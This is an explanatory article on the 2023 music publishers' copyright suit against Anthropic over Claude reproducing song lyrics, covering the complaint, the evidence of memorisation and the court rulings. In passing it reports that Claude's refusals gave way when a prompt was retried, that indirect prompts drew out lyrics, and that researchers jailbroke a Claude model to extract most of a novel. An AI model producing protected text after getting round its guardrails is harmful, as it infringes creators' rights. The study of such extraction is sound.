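# Concord v. Anthropic: the 2023 complaint over song lyrics in Claude

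## The publishers, the 500 songs and what the suit asked for

On 18 October 2023 eight music publishing companies sued Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the AI model Claude, in the federal court in Nashville, Tennessee (case number 3:23-cv-01092). In Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), the publishers alleged that Anthropic had copied their song lyrics without permission to train Claude, and that Claude then reproduced them for users, including some who had not asked for them. They accused the company of infringing copyright directly, contributing to infringement by Claude's users, profiting from infringement it could have controlled, and removing copyright management information (CMI), the details such as title, author and owner that identify a work. Anthropic denies infringement and maintains that training on lyrics is fair use, a defence in US law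 that permits some unlicensed uses.

Authors and visual artists had already sued other AI developers. This suit appeared to be the first over song lyrics and the first against Anthropic, as Brittain reported in *Music publishers sue AI company Anthropic over song lyrics* (2023). The same law firm has since brought two more music suits against the company, according to Fortune (2026).

A large language model such as Claude is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a collection of text called a training corpus. According to the publishers, Claude's corpus contained billions or trillions of words.

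### Copyright in lyrics

A recorded song usually carries two copyrights, one for the recording and one for the musical composition, which is the words and music the songwriters wrote. Typing out a song's lyrics copies part of the composition but not the recording. The publishers sued only over compositions.

A music publisher promotes songwriters' compositions to record companies and artists, sells licences to use them, collects the income and pays the writers their share. To do this it needs to own or control the copyright, which in US law consists of several separate rights. The publishers relied on the rights to copy a work, to prepare derivative works (adaptations and other new works based on it), to distribute copies to the public and to display the work publicly. They did not rely on the right of public performance, which brings in money when a song is played on the radio or in a concert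 hall.

The publishers alleged that Anthropic infringed by copying lyrics when it gathered and processed the training corpus, and again by copying, distributing and displaying them in the output Claude produces in response to prompts.

### The parties in 2023

Concord, the first-named plaintiff, is the only one headquartered in Tennessee. In 2023 it held rights in more than 800,000 musical works, including "7 Rings", recorded by Ariana Grande, and "Humble and Kind", recorded by Tim McGraw. It merged with the music company BMG in September 2026. Six of the eight plaintiffs belong to Universal Music Publishing Group, one of the largest music publishers in the world. All six are based in Santa Monica, California, though one of them, Capitol CMG, had more than 100 employees in Brentwood, Tennessee. ABKCO, an independent publisher in New York, holds rights in songs by Sam Cooke and by Mick Jagger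 and Keith Richards.

Former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021. By the time of the suit, it was reportedly valued at $5 billion or more, and Amazon had announced an investment of up to $4 billion in September 2023. Its newest model, Claude 2, had been released in July 2023. People could talk to Claude on Anthropic's website, free within limits or for $20 a month, and businesses could build it into their own software through a paid connection called an API. Anthropic charged these businesses by the amount of text going in and coming out. Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs argued that it therefore earned money once when a customer's user asked for a lyric and again when Claude supplied it.

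### Exhibit A

The publishers attached a numbered list of 500 songs to the complaint as Exhibit A. They stated that every song had a valid registration with the US Copyright Office that covered its lyrics, and that Claude's output was identical or strikingly similar to the lyrics of each one.

The publishers discussed some of the songs in the body of the complaint. Concord claimed rights to Katy Perry's "Roar" and Louis Armstrong's "What a Wonderful World". Universal claimed the disco hit "I Will Survive", Garth Brooks's country song "Friends in Low Places", Lynyrd Skynyrd's "Sweet Home Alabama" and the rap that opens *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*. ABKCO claimed the Rolling Stones' "You Can't Always Get What You Want".

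The publishers called Exhibit A "illustrative and non-exhaustive" and reserved the right to amend it. They say they control millions of compositions, so the list is a starting point and not a limit on what they think Anthropic copied. The number has barely changed since. IPWatchdog's *Music Publishers File New Piracy Suit Against Anthropic Alleging Mass Torrenting* (January 2026) put the first case at 499 compositions.

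### The market for licensed lyrics

The publishers license songs for recordings, sheet music, films and advertisements. They also earn money by licensing the words alone to lyrics websites and to aggregators, which supply lyrics to other services. Those licences often require the site to credit the songwriters.

The publishers argued that Claude does the same job as these sites without paying. They said that someone who gets a song's lyrics from Claude has no reason to visit a licensed site, so the site loses a visitor and the publisher and songwriter eventually lose income. They added that free copying puts sites that pay at an unfair disadvantage and weakens the market for future licences. They also said Anthropic had never tried to license their lyrics. Anthropic answers that fair use requires no licence.

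This economic account is plausible, but in 2023 the publishers offered little evidence for it. They gave no figure for what they earn from licensing lyrics and no estimate of how many people had switched from a lyrics site to Claude. They said the copying was so broad that the financial damage was effectively impossible to measure. That position could help them in court, because a judge is more willing to order a defendant to stop when money cannot repair the harm. But it also leaves their claim of lost sales resting on inference, which matters because the effect on the market for a work is one of the four factors courts consider in deciding fair use.

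### Anthropic's principles as an argument against it

Anthropic presents itself as a safety company, and the publishers set out to use this against it. The company trains Claude partly by a method it calls constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles, the "constitution", to guide the model towards helpful and harmless answers. The publishers noted that many of these principles call for avoiding illegal activity and respecting property rights, yet the document leaves out protection for copyright, which the United States Constitution expressly empowers Congress to grant to authors. They also quoted Anthropic's concession that "constitutions aren't a panacea".

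The publishers based a second argument on the terms of service that Anthropic published in September 2023, which barred others from using its content to "develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". They wrote that Anthropic "cannot have it both ways", because it was forbidding other people to do with its text what it had done with theirs.

Neither argument adds much to the publishers' legal case. None of the four claims depends on what the constitution contains, and a general principle against unlawful conduct would cover copyright infringement even if the document didn't name it. The terms of service are a contract with people who choose to use Claude. A company can restrict its customers by contract and still believe that copyright law lets it train on published text, so the two positions are awkward together but not contradictory. The publishers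 requested a jury trial, and the passages are probably more useful for persuading jurors.

### What the publishers asked for

The publishers wanted a judgment that Anthropic had wilfully infringed their copyrights. They also wanted injunctions, during the case and permanently, to stop the infringement and the removal of CMI. The injunctions would protect all of the publishers' copyrights, which covered far more than the 500 songs.

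They also asked the court to make Anthropic account for its training data and methods by identifying the lyrics and other copyrighted works it had trained its models on, explaining how it had collected and processed them, and naming any third parties that had supplied them. Another order would require Anthropic to destroy all infringing copies under the court's supervision and file a sworn report that it had done so. The publishers did not explicitly ask for the models to be destroyed, so the reach of such an order could depend on whether a trained model counts as a copy of the lyrics in its training data.

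The demand for money rests mainly on statutory damages, sums that a court can award within limits set by law and without proof of the actual loss. For publishers who call their loss unmeasurable, that is a considerable convenience. The complaint gives the two maximums, and the Copyright Act sets the ordinary minimum of $750 a work. Applied to 500 songs, they come to:

| Basis of the award | Rate | For 500 songs |
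|---|---|---|
| Infringement, maximum if wilful | $150,000 per work | $75 million |
| Infringement, ordinary minimum | $750 per work | $375,000 |
| CMI, maximum, assuming one violation per song | $25,000 per violation | $12.5 million |

The highest award for infringement is 200 times the lowest, which explains why the publishers pleaded wilfulness under every claim. The CMI figure is less certain than the others because the law counts each CMI violation, and one song could involve several. The two maximums total $87.5 million, less than 2 per cent of the $5 billion at which investors reportedly valued Anthropic. The company could have survived financially if it lost on all 500 songs, though a longer list would have raised the total proportionally. The publishers kept the option of claiming their actual losses and Anthropic's profits instead, and they also asked for legal fees and interest.

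### From Nashville to California

Before any court could consider these demands, the parties fought for eight months over where the case belonged. A court needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the particular defendant, and it has that power over a company from another state only if the company has enough contact with the court's state. The publishers said that Anthropic sold its services to people and businesses in Tennessee, that Claude delivered infringing lyrics to users there, and that the harm occurred there too, to a Nashville company and to songwriters whom all of the publishers represent.

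Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the suit or at least send it to California. It called the complaint a "negotiating tactic disguised as a federal court complaint" with no connection to Tennessee, according to Mealey's' *AI Music Copyright Defendant Says Tennessee Jurisdiction Strikes Wrong Beat* (2023). In January 2024 the publishers replied that Anthropic was wrong to accept jurisdiction "only in its Silicon Valley backyard", a phrase that appears in Law360's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*.

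Judge Waverly Crenshaw sided with Anthropic on 24 June 2024. His opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, begins with where the company operated. Anthropic had created and trained Claude in California, using computers and data in Virginia, and ran the model on servers in Iowa. Three of its 261 employees lived in Tennessee.

Because courts treat copyright infringement as an intentional wrong, the judge applied a three-part test. The defendant must have acted intentionally, expressly aimed the act at the state, and caused harm that it knew the plaintiff was likely to suffer there. The judge assumed the first and third parts in the publishers' favour, at least for Concord, and decided the matter on the second. The publishers' burden at that stage was "relatively slight", but they failed to meet it on any of four grounds.

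The publishers pointed first to the three employees, including a senior manager who had promoted Claude on social media. Judge Crenshaw found no allegation that Anthropic had recruited them to work in Tennessee, required them to live there or told them to build business there. It had only let them work from home, and none of the manager's posts mentioned the state. Anthropic's contracts with three Tennessee businesses did not help the publishers either. They relied on *Cole v. Mileti*, a 1998 appeal ruling in which a contract negotiated by telephone and letter was enough to bring an out-of-state defendant into an Ohio court. The judge replied that *Cole* was a dispute about the contract itself, between partners with a long history in Ohio, while this was a copyright case.

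The two remaining grounds concerned Claude's users. Complete Music Update's *AI lawsuit filed by music publishers in Tennessee move to California* (2024) summarises the judge's answers. He said a website open to everyone is aimed at Tennessee only if some of its interactions are specifically intended for people there. The publishers had found Tennessee-related questions in Claude's training material, including one about how to make Nashville hot chicken, but he did not think this was specific enough. He thought the claim that Anthropic infringed copyright inside the state rested on people in Tennessee using the website, an argument he had already rejected.

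On this reasoning, a copyright owner cannot sue a chatbot's developer in a state merely because people there use the chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins California Transfer for Lyrics Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reported that the judge granted the transfer instead of dismissing the suit, so the publishers did not have to start again. He did not rule on whether Anthropic had infringed.

The Northern District of California received the file on 26 June 2024 and gave it a new case number, 3:24-cv-03811, according to Justia's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024). The publishers' motion for a preliminary injunction, which would restrain Anthropic until the case was decided, was still pending when the case left Tennessee. They had filed the motion on 16 November 2023, a date given in Cleary Gottlieb's *Anthropic Wins Transfer to California in AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2024),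 and had later asked the Nashville court about its status.

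## How the complaint says Claude copied lyrics

The publishers could read Claude's answers, but Anthropic had not published the contents of the training corpus. They therefore inferred the alleged copying during training from general knowledge of how companies build language models, one of Anthropic's research papers, and Claude's answers.

### From web page to model

Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs alleged that Anthropic either scraped text from websites, using automated programs to visit and download pages, or used collections that other organisations had scraped. In both cases, the first alleged copy is made when a page of lyrics is saved on Anthropic's servers.

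Anthropic then cleans the text, removing duplicates, offensive language and anything else it does not want. The publishers objected mainly that the company was already removing text for its own reasons at this stage but did not remove copyrighted work.

Next, Anthropic loads the corpus into memory and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software can handle as numbers. The publishers counted this as further copying, because the software has to reproduce the text to divide and store it. During training, the software works through the tokens and adjusts billions of numerical values, called parameters, so that the model gets better at predicting the next token.

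The last step is finetuning, which turns a program that continues a text into an assistant that answers questions. People or other AI systems judge the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answers more likely. The publishers said only that this step may require additional copies.

Anthropic (2024) described the process similarly when it opposed the publishers' request for an injunction that January. It said Claude 2's corpus combined public text from the internet, datasets licensed from other businesses and material written by paid crowd workers. It said it had not sought out lyrics or given them extra weight, and that they made up a "minuscule fraction" of the corpus. It also said the finished model stores parameters, not the texts, and cited the publishers' own expert, Ben Zhao, who had written that Claude is not a simple database of its training content.

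The allegation about scraping and tokenising does not depend on that description of the finished model. If Anthropic downloaded a lyric and loaded it into memory, it made copies whether or not the model kept one.

### The case that the lyrics were in the corpus

The publishers first cited a 2021 paper in which Anthropic's researchers reported training on data from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages in bulk and lets anyone download them. Lyrics websites are part of the public web, so the publishers reasoned that a model trained on Common Crawl had probably been trained on their lyrics.

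This was a reasonable guess, but it could have been wrong. The paper appeared more than a year before Anthropic released Claude, and the company could have changed its sources or filtered them differently in the meantime. Common Crawl also doesn't include every page on the web. Anthropic soon resolved some of the uncertainty by acknowledging that it had used datasets compiled by non-profits for researchers. It said any lyrics in them were a by-product of collecting text on the necessary scale.

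The second ground was that if Claude could write out a song almost word for word, the lyrics must have been in its training data. This is hard to dispute for a complete lyric, because two writers might independently come up with the same line, but not the same several hundred words in the same order. Claude could not search the web in 2023, so it was not looking the songs up as it answered. The prompts that the publishers quoted did not contain the lyrics either.

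The inference is weaker where only a phrase or two matches, since songs share many stock phrases. It also doesn't show where Claude learned a song, which might have been an unlicensed lyrics site, a licensed one, a fan's blog or all three. A model may fail to reproduce text that was in its corpus, so such a failure doesn't show that the text was absent.

Anthropic has since confirmed part of the complaint's account. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion asking judge to rule that* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it trained at least one Claude model on a dataset containing the lyrics to at least 100 of the publishers' works. According to the publishers' filing, Anthropic does not deny that their lyrics are in Claude's training data. The publishers named Common Crawl and The Pile, another large public collection of text, as sources.

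### What the publishers typed

In the simplest prompts, the user named a song and asked for its lyrics. The publishers said that Claude responded to requests for "Roar", "I Will Survive", "Friends in Low Places" and "You Can't Always Get What You Want" with identical or nearly identical lyrics. They set the original lyrics beside Claude's answers so that readers could compare them line by line.

Other prompts described a song's subject without naming the song or its performer. Claude produced lyrics from Don McLean's "American Pie" when asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, the rock and roll singer killed in a plane crash in 1959. It produced lyrics from the *Fresh Prince* theme when asked for a song about moving from Philadelphia to Bel Air.

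These examples are more damaging to Anthropic than the first group, because a person who asks for a new song has no reason to expect an old one. The lyrics of "American Pie" never mention Buddy Holly by name, so Claude had probably learned the connection from articles about the song as well as the song itself. The *Fresh Prince* prompt summarises the plot of the theme song, so whoever typed it presumably knew which song they wanted.

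The publishers also asked for the chords to "Daddy Sang Bass", which Johnny Cash recorded, and Claude gave them lyrics as well. Guitar websites usually print chords above the words, so a model trained on such pages would tend to produce the two together. Asked to write in the style of Lynyrd Skynyrd and Louis Armstrong, Claude produced lines from "Sweet Home Alabama" and "What a Wonderful World". Copyright protects the words of a song but not an artist's style.

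The side-by-side comparisons for these indirect requests need more careful reading than the first four, which were meant to show that Claude delivered a whole song on request. Here a reader has to pick out the copied lines from the rest of Claude's text and judge how much of the song they make up. In a later filing, the publishers themselves described some outputs of this kind as "mashups and mangled copies".

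The publishers alleged that Claude sometimes declined to give lyrics on copyright grounds, then gave them when someone entered the same prompt again. Anthropic pointed out that in one of the publishers' own exhibits, Zhao had recorded Claude refusing a request for "I Will Survive", one of the songs the publishers said it reproduced. Anthropic took the refusal as proof that it already had guardrails against giving out copyrighted lyrics before the lawsuit, but the refusal is equally good evidence that those guardrails were unreliable.

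### Why a model can recite a song

Researchers call this memorisation. Each time a passage appears in training, the software adjusts the model's parameters to make each word in the passage slightly more likely to follow the words before it. Most passages appear once or a few times and have only a general influence, but a popular lyric may appear on hundreds of pages in nearly the same words. The small adjustments then add up until the model, given one line, is very likely to produce the next. It can generate the lyric one token at a time without looking it up in a stored copy.

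To reproduce a whole lyric exactly, a model must give the correct token a very high probability at every step. If a lyric is 400 tokens long and the correct token has a 99 per cent chance each time, the model will reproduce the whole lyric without an error only about 2 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed about two times in three. This is why a model can produce a nearly perfect copy with a few wrong words.

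Chance can also explain the inconsistent refusals. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce an apology on one attempt and the first line of a song on the next. The rest of the answer tends to follow from how it begins.

Developers try to limit memorisation by deduplication, the removal of repeated texts from the corpus before training. Anthropic said that when Claude did reproduce training texts, they had often escaped this process. Lyrics are likely to escape it because two websites may transcribe the same song with different punctuation, headings or line breaks, and a program that looks for exact duplicates will keep both.

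In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested how much of various books language models had memorised. They gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. For 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so. It had memorised most of the other books tested far less well, so we can infer little about an obscure book from the result for a famous one.

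Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial chatbots in *Extracting books from production language models* and recovered 95.8 per cent of the same novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had to jailbreak the model first, by wording prompts to get around its guardrails. They recovered 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and more than 70 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 without jailbreaking them. The experiment used a later Claude than the one in the complaint, and a book instead of songs. But a lyric is far shorter than a novel, so a model has far fewer chances to make a mistake, and lyrics are probably repeated on more web pages.

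### A bug or a purpose

Anthropic does not dispute that memorisation happens, but says it did not want it to. In January 2024 it said that any failure of its guardrails was "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'" and that it included songs in the corpus so that Claude could learn how language works in all its forms. It argued that a model trained without rap lyrics could not sensibly answer a question about rap.

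The publishers now say that Anthropic's records contradict this. Music Business Worldwide reports that they cited an August 2023 internal memo saying models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT", and testimony by Benjamin Mann, a co-founder, that some content is "worth memorizing". They also cited a finetuning dataset that Anthropic had made public. According to the publishers, it contains requests for lyrics to songs in the lawsuit, and Anthropic's human reviewers chose answers with accurate lyrics over answers with errors.

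The memo shows that someone at Anthropic knew about memorisation two months before the publishers sued, but not that Anthropic wanted it. Mann's remark could refer to many things that a useful assistant should memorise. Of the three pieces of evidence, the dataset helps the publishers most. A reviewer who picks the accurate lyric may only mean to reward accuracy, but that choice still trains the model to recite the song.

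### Who was asking, and how often

Anthropic also objected that the publishers had produced the evidence themselves. They and an outside firm, BCGuardian, had opened accounts and typed the prompts, beginning as early as June 2023. Anthropic said there was no evidence that any other user had received the lyrics, and little reason for anyone to try to get them from Claude, since many websites show lyrics for free. It argued from the same facts that the publishers, not Anthropic, had made the copies in the legal sense.

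Anthropic added that the publishers had disclosed their successes but not their failures. Zhao had called some of the prompts "attacks" and conceded that "getting consistent results of this sort from Claude is unlikely". Anthropic's early checks suggested that many of the attempts had failed. The criticism was fair, because 500 successes in 600 attempts would mean that Claude reproduced lyrics far more readily than 500 in 60,000. But "attack" does not accurately describe a plain request for the lyrics to "Roar".

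Only Anthropic's records could show what ordinary users had received, and the two sides argued about how many records to examine. The publishers wanted 24.5 million, which they said would capture rare events as well as common ones, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties in Concord Music v. Anthropic dispute sampling protocol for Claude prompts* (2025). They got 5 million. If Claude gave out one of these lyrics once in every million exchanges, a random sample of 5 million would contain about five examples, and a sample of 24.5 million would contain about 25.

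By October 2025 the parties had three sets of prompts and answers, which they described in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court’s October 12, 2025 Order* (2025):

| Set | Size | How the parties selected it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5 million pairs | At random from six months of Claude's records |
| Targeted search | About 15,000 pairs | By searching the same six months for titles and lyrics from the lawsuit |
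| Publishers' tests | About 5,000 pairs | By the publishers, from their own investigation |

Only the random sample can show how common such answers were in general use. The targeted set leaves out nearly everything unrelated to the songs, so it would greatly overstate the share of answers containing lyrics. It also includes some of the publishers' own tests, which must be removed before counting what real users received.

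On 12 October, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen, who was handling the evidence disputes, had ordered the publishers to count their own prompts in the random sample and say how many had produced lyrics and how many had failed. Anthropic asked for the same three numbers for the targeted set. The publishers replied that figures from a non-random set could be "highly misleading". They were right about general use, but Anthropic wanted to know how often the publishers' own attempts had failed, which a count can show. The judge granted the request, as *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic that it should be allowed* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reported that November.

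She ordered the publishers to give these numbers to Anthropic, not to the public. The joint statement gives the size of each set but not how often Claude produced lyrics in any of them.

In March 2026, the publishers gave more examples in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). They said that direct requests in their own tests had produced verbatim or nearly verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs then in the case, and that dozens of indirect prompts had produced lyrics too. Robert Leonard, a linguistics professor they hired as an expert, compared Claude's answers with the songs and found that the wording substantially matched. This is strong evidence that Claude could reproduce each song at least once, but it doesn't show how many attempts that took.

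The publishers also answered the objection that nobody else had received the lyrics. Music Business Worldwide reports that, according to the publishers, Anthropic's records show Claude giving their lyrics to users who had asked for translations, chords, homework help, search-optimized articles or new songs, and in many cases had not asked for existing lyrics. If the records do show this, Anthropic's statement of January 2024 was accurate only about the evidence available at the time. The publishers also said that Claude continued to produce lyrics, including those of "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas", even with the guardrails Anthropic added after they sued.

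## The four legal claims and what the court did with them

The publishers' complaint has four counts. Count I accuses Anthropic of infringing copyright itself. Counts II and III seek to hold it liable for infringement by Claude's users, and Count IV accuses it of removing copyright management information (CMI). Anthropic moved twice to dismiss Counts II through IV, but it never moved to dismiss Count I, which it contested on the evidence.

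On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would plausibly make the defendant liable. Anthropic first moved to dismiss three counts on 15 August 2024. Judge Eumi Lee granted the motion on 26 March 2025 but gave the publishers 30 days to amend their complaint, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reported. They did so on 25 April, and Anthropic moved to dismiss the same three counts on 9 May. Judge Lee denied that motion on 6 October, in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). Six months later, the publishers dropped two of those three counts.

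| Count | March 2025 | October 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, direct infringement | No challenge | No challenge | Live |
| II, contributory infringement | Dismissed, with leave to amend | Survived | Given up by the publishers |
| III, vicarious infringement | Dismissed, with leave to amend | Survived | Given up by the publishers |
| IV, removal of CMI | Dismissed, with leave to amend | Survived | Live |

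Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the material facts are undisputed. Judge Lee had not ruled by early December 2026.

### Count I: direct infringement

A plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant did something the law reserves to the owner, such as copying the work. The defendant's state of mind affects damages but not liability, so a company that copies a song by accident still infringes.

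The publishers allege copying both in training and in Claude's output. In March 2026 they asked Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic had directly infringed 499 works in both ways, according to *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) on PayAuthors, a site that follows copyright cases against AI companies. Anthropic ran the training itself and admits that its data included some of the lyrics, so its main defence there is fair use. For the output, it has another defence, that somebody else made the copies.

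This defence relies on the volitional conduct rule, under which a defendant is directly liable for a copy only if its own conduct caused the copy. Despite its name, the rule concerns causation, not intent. It protects people who own machines that others operate, such as photocopiers and internet servers. In a 2008 case about Cablevision's remote video recorder, a federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who ordered a recording made the copy, even though the equipment sat on the company's premises. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Lee, looks for more than the general operation of a system. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), it asked whether the defendant had exercised control over the copying, selected the material or instigated the copy.

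Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in the case (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). The publishers reply that Anthropic's guardrails prove that it controls what Claude produces (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is illegal.

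The publishers' guardrails argument is limited because being able to block a copy is different from making one. The law has a separate claim, vicarious infringement, for defendants who could have stopped someone else from infringing. If filtering made a company the maker of every copy its filter missed, a website that screened its users' uploads could be worse off than one that didn't. Amodei's remark about what a model should do doesn't settle who is responsible when the model does something else.

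The publishers have a better argument based on how Claude works. Someone using a photocopier supplies the page to be copied, whereas someone who asks Claude for "Roar" supplies only a title, and a model that Anthropic trained produces the words. That user still chose the song. But a user who asked for a song about Buddy Holly's death and received lines from "American Pie" didn't choose the work or ask for a copy, so it would be odd to treat them as the only person who made one.

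The publishers complain of exact lyrics, distorted versions and new songs that compete with theirs. Each raises different questions, so Judge Lee could reach a different answer for each. At a hearing in late October 2026, she said she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

The source of the prompts matters less if Anthropic makes the copies. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), a portrait studio sent an investigator to a photo lab with pictures to duplicate, and an appeals court held that the lab's copies infringed even though the studio had arranged the request. The publishers' tests look similar. But if the person typing the prompt makes the copy, as Anthropic contends, then the publishers' agents copied the publishers' songs with permission, and those outputs do not infringe.

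### Count II: contributory infringement

Under the test Judge Lee applied in 2025, a defendant was liable for contributory infringement if it knew of another person's infringement and either materially contributed to it or induced it. Inducement means deliberately encouraging people to infringe, for example by advertising a program as a way to get free music. The operator of a computer system could materially contribute without encouraging anyone, if it knew specific infringing material was available on the system, could have taken simple measures to prevent further damage, and kept providing access. The publishers pleaded both material contribution and inducement.

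Counts II and III both require an infringer other than Anthropic. According to the summary of the March ruling in MLex's *Anthropic wins dismissal of US claims in copyright case* (2025), the 2023 complaint alleged what unidentified users "can" do with Claude but did not clearly describe an infringement that any of them had committed. The publishers had detailed records of their own investigators' prompts, but these couldn't show infringement by a third party, because a person who copies a song on the owner's behalf has permission.

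Count II's second defect in March was that the publishers had not alleged facts showing that Anthropic knew about users' infringement, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025).

The amended complaint's allegations about knowledge mainly concerned the guardrails. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had adopted guardrails before the lawsuit because it had detected Claude reproducing lyrics. They said it collected prompts and outputs containing their lyrics while improving the guardrails, and received a notice each time a request for lyrics triggered one. They also said it had studied how users got around them and found cases in which Claude gave out lyrics anyway.

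Anthropic replied that this was "not true". Judge Lee told it to dispute the facts later, because at that stage she had to accept the publishers' allegations as true. She found that the allegations showed actual knowledge of specific infringements, so she did not need the publishers' four other arguments about knowledge. She also left open whether having reason to know would be enough.

The alleged study of failed guardrails would be much better evidence than the notices of blocked requests, because it would show Anthropic looking at copies that users had received. A notice that a guardrail blocked a request shows that somebody tried to get a lyric and failed, so there may have been no infringing copy.

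The allegations Judge Lee relied on included no identified user. The publishers now said that "countless users" had asked Claude for their lyrics, and the lack of an identified user was no longer a problem for them because Anthropic's second motion challenged only the knowledge element of Count II. Anthropic's position later shifted in a way that could have helped the publishers. In 2024 it faulted them for not showing that any user had infringed, but by 2026 it was arguing under Count I that the users were the direct infringers.

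### Count III: vicarious infringement

A defendant is vicariously liable for infringement if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it, even if it does not know about the infringement. The classic example is a market owner who rents stalls to sellers of pirated records and could throw them out.

The publishers argued that Anthropic had control because it has power over its own model, including the guardrails. They argued that it had a financial interest because it earns API fees on both a request for a lyric and Claude's answer, and because the lyrics in the training corpus make Claude more attractive to customers.

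Anthropic objected that the alleged financial benefit was only an interest in Claude's general business. In March 2025 Judge Lee found the financial allegations sufficient but dismissed the claim because the publishers had not pleaded an infringement by a user. Anthropic repeated its objection in its May 2025 motion, openly to preserve it for appeal. Judge Lee rejected it again and, because Anthropic disputed nothing else about the claim, let the claim go ahead.

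The API fees connect Anthropic's income to particular outputs, so they help the publishers' case more than monthly subscription fees would. But Anthropic earns no more from a page of lyrics than from a page of cooking advice of the same length. The publishers would have had to show at trial that the lyrics drew customers, and free lyrics websites would have made that difficult.

### *Cox v. Sony* and the end of Counts II and III

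On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court changed the law behind Count II. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirating music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion in 2019. The Court ruled for Cox. It held that a company that provides a service is liable for contributory infringement only if it intends people to use the service to infringe, and that continuing to provide the service while knowing about the infringement is not enough. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company induced the infringement or tailored the service to it.

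Judge Lee had upheld Count II on the kind of knowledge that *Cox* made insufficient. The publishers had also pleaded inducement, but to win on it they would have needed evidence that Anthropic encouraged people to get copyrighted lyrics from Claude. The guardrails had helped show knowledge, but they are evidence against intent, because a company that wants its customers to infringe has little reason to block them. It would also have been hard to describe Claude as a service tailored to copying songs, since people use it for everything from coding to homework.

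On 20 April 2026, the day Anthropic's motion for summary judgment was due, the publishers filed Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026), so they could not bring those claims again. They had told Anthropic only the day before. The notice gives no reason. Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026) describes *Cox* as the likely reason. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *On same day Anthropic's summary judgment motion is due* (2026) also suggests *Cox*, but points out that the ruling was already almost four weeks old.

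*Cox* is a good explanation for why the publishers dropped Count II, but not for why they dropped Count III, since the Supreme Court's ruling did not concern vicarious infringement. An appeals court had rejected the record companies' vicarious infringement claim in 2024 because Cox charged its subscribers the same flat fee whether or not they pirated anything, and Anthropic's API fees work differently. The publishers may have decided that Count III wasn't worth pursuing. They would have had to prove infringements by real users, and the claim would have added little money if they also won on Count I, because statutory damages are awarded once per work.

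To withdraw the two claims at that stage, the publishers needed Anthropic's written consent or the judge's permission, and Anthropic had not consented. The publishers said they would ask for permission if it continued to refuse. Four days later, in the Northern District of California's *Concord Music v. Anthropic STAY ORDER April 24 2026* (2026), Judge Lee wrote that they had "sought to dismiss" claims with prejudice, but she did not say that the claims had been dismissed. Anthropic has asked her to enter judgment in its favour on both. The difference is mostly formal, since the publishers have given up the claims for good either way.

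However, if Judge Lee decides on Count I that users make the copies in Claude's output, the publishers no longer have a claim that would hold Anthropic responsible for their users' copying. They would still have their claim over the training copies.

### Count IV: removing copyright management information

Section 1202(b) of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, protects copyright management information (CMI). The publishers claim that Anthropic violated Section 1202(b)(1), which forbids intentionally removing or altering CMI, when it prepared the training corpus. They also claim that Claude's output violates Section 1202(b)(3), which forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed its CMI without permission.

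Suppose, for example, a website prints the lyrics of "Born to Be Wild" with the title, the name of the songwriter, Mars Bonfire, and a copyright notice at the foot of the page. If Anthropic's software saves the lyrics but discards Bonfire's name and the notice, it may have removed copyright management information (CMI) under section 1202(b)(1). If Claude later gives a user the lyrics without the name or the notice, Anthropic may have distributed a copy without its CMI under section 1202(b)(3).

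Either act is unlawful only if Anthropic had two kinds of knowledge. First, it must have known about the removal, either because it stripped the credit from "Born to Be Wild" on purpose or because it distributed the words knowing the credit was gone. Second, it must have known, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. A company that deletes Bonfire's name to save storage space, with no reason to think this will help anyone infringe, has only the first kind of knowledge.

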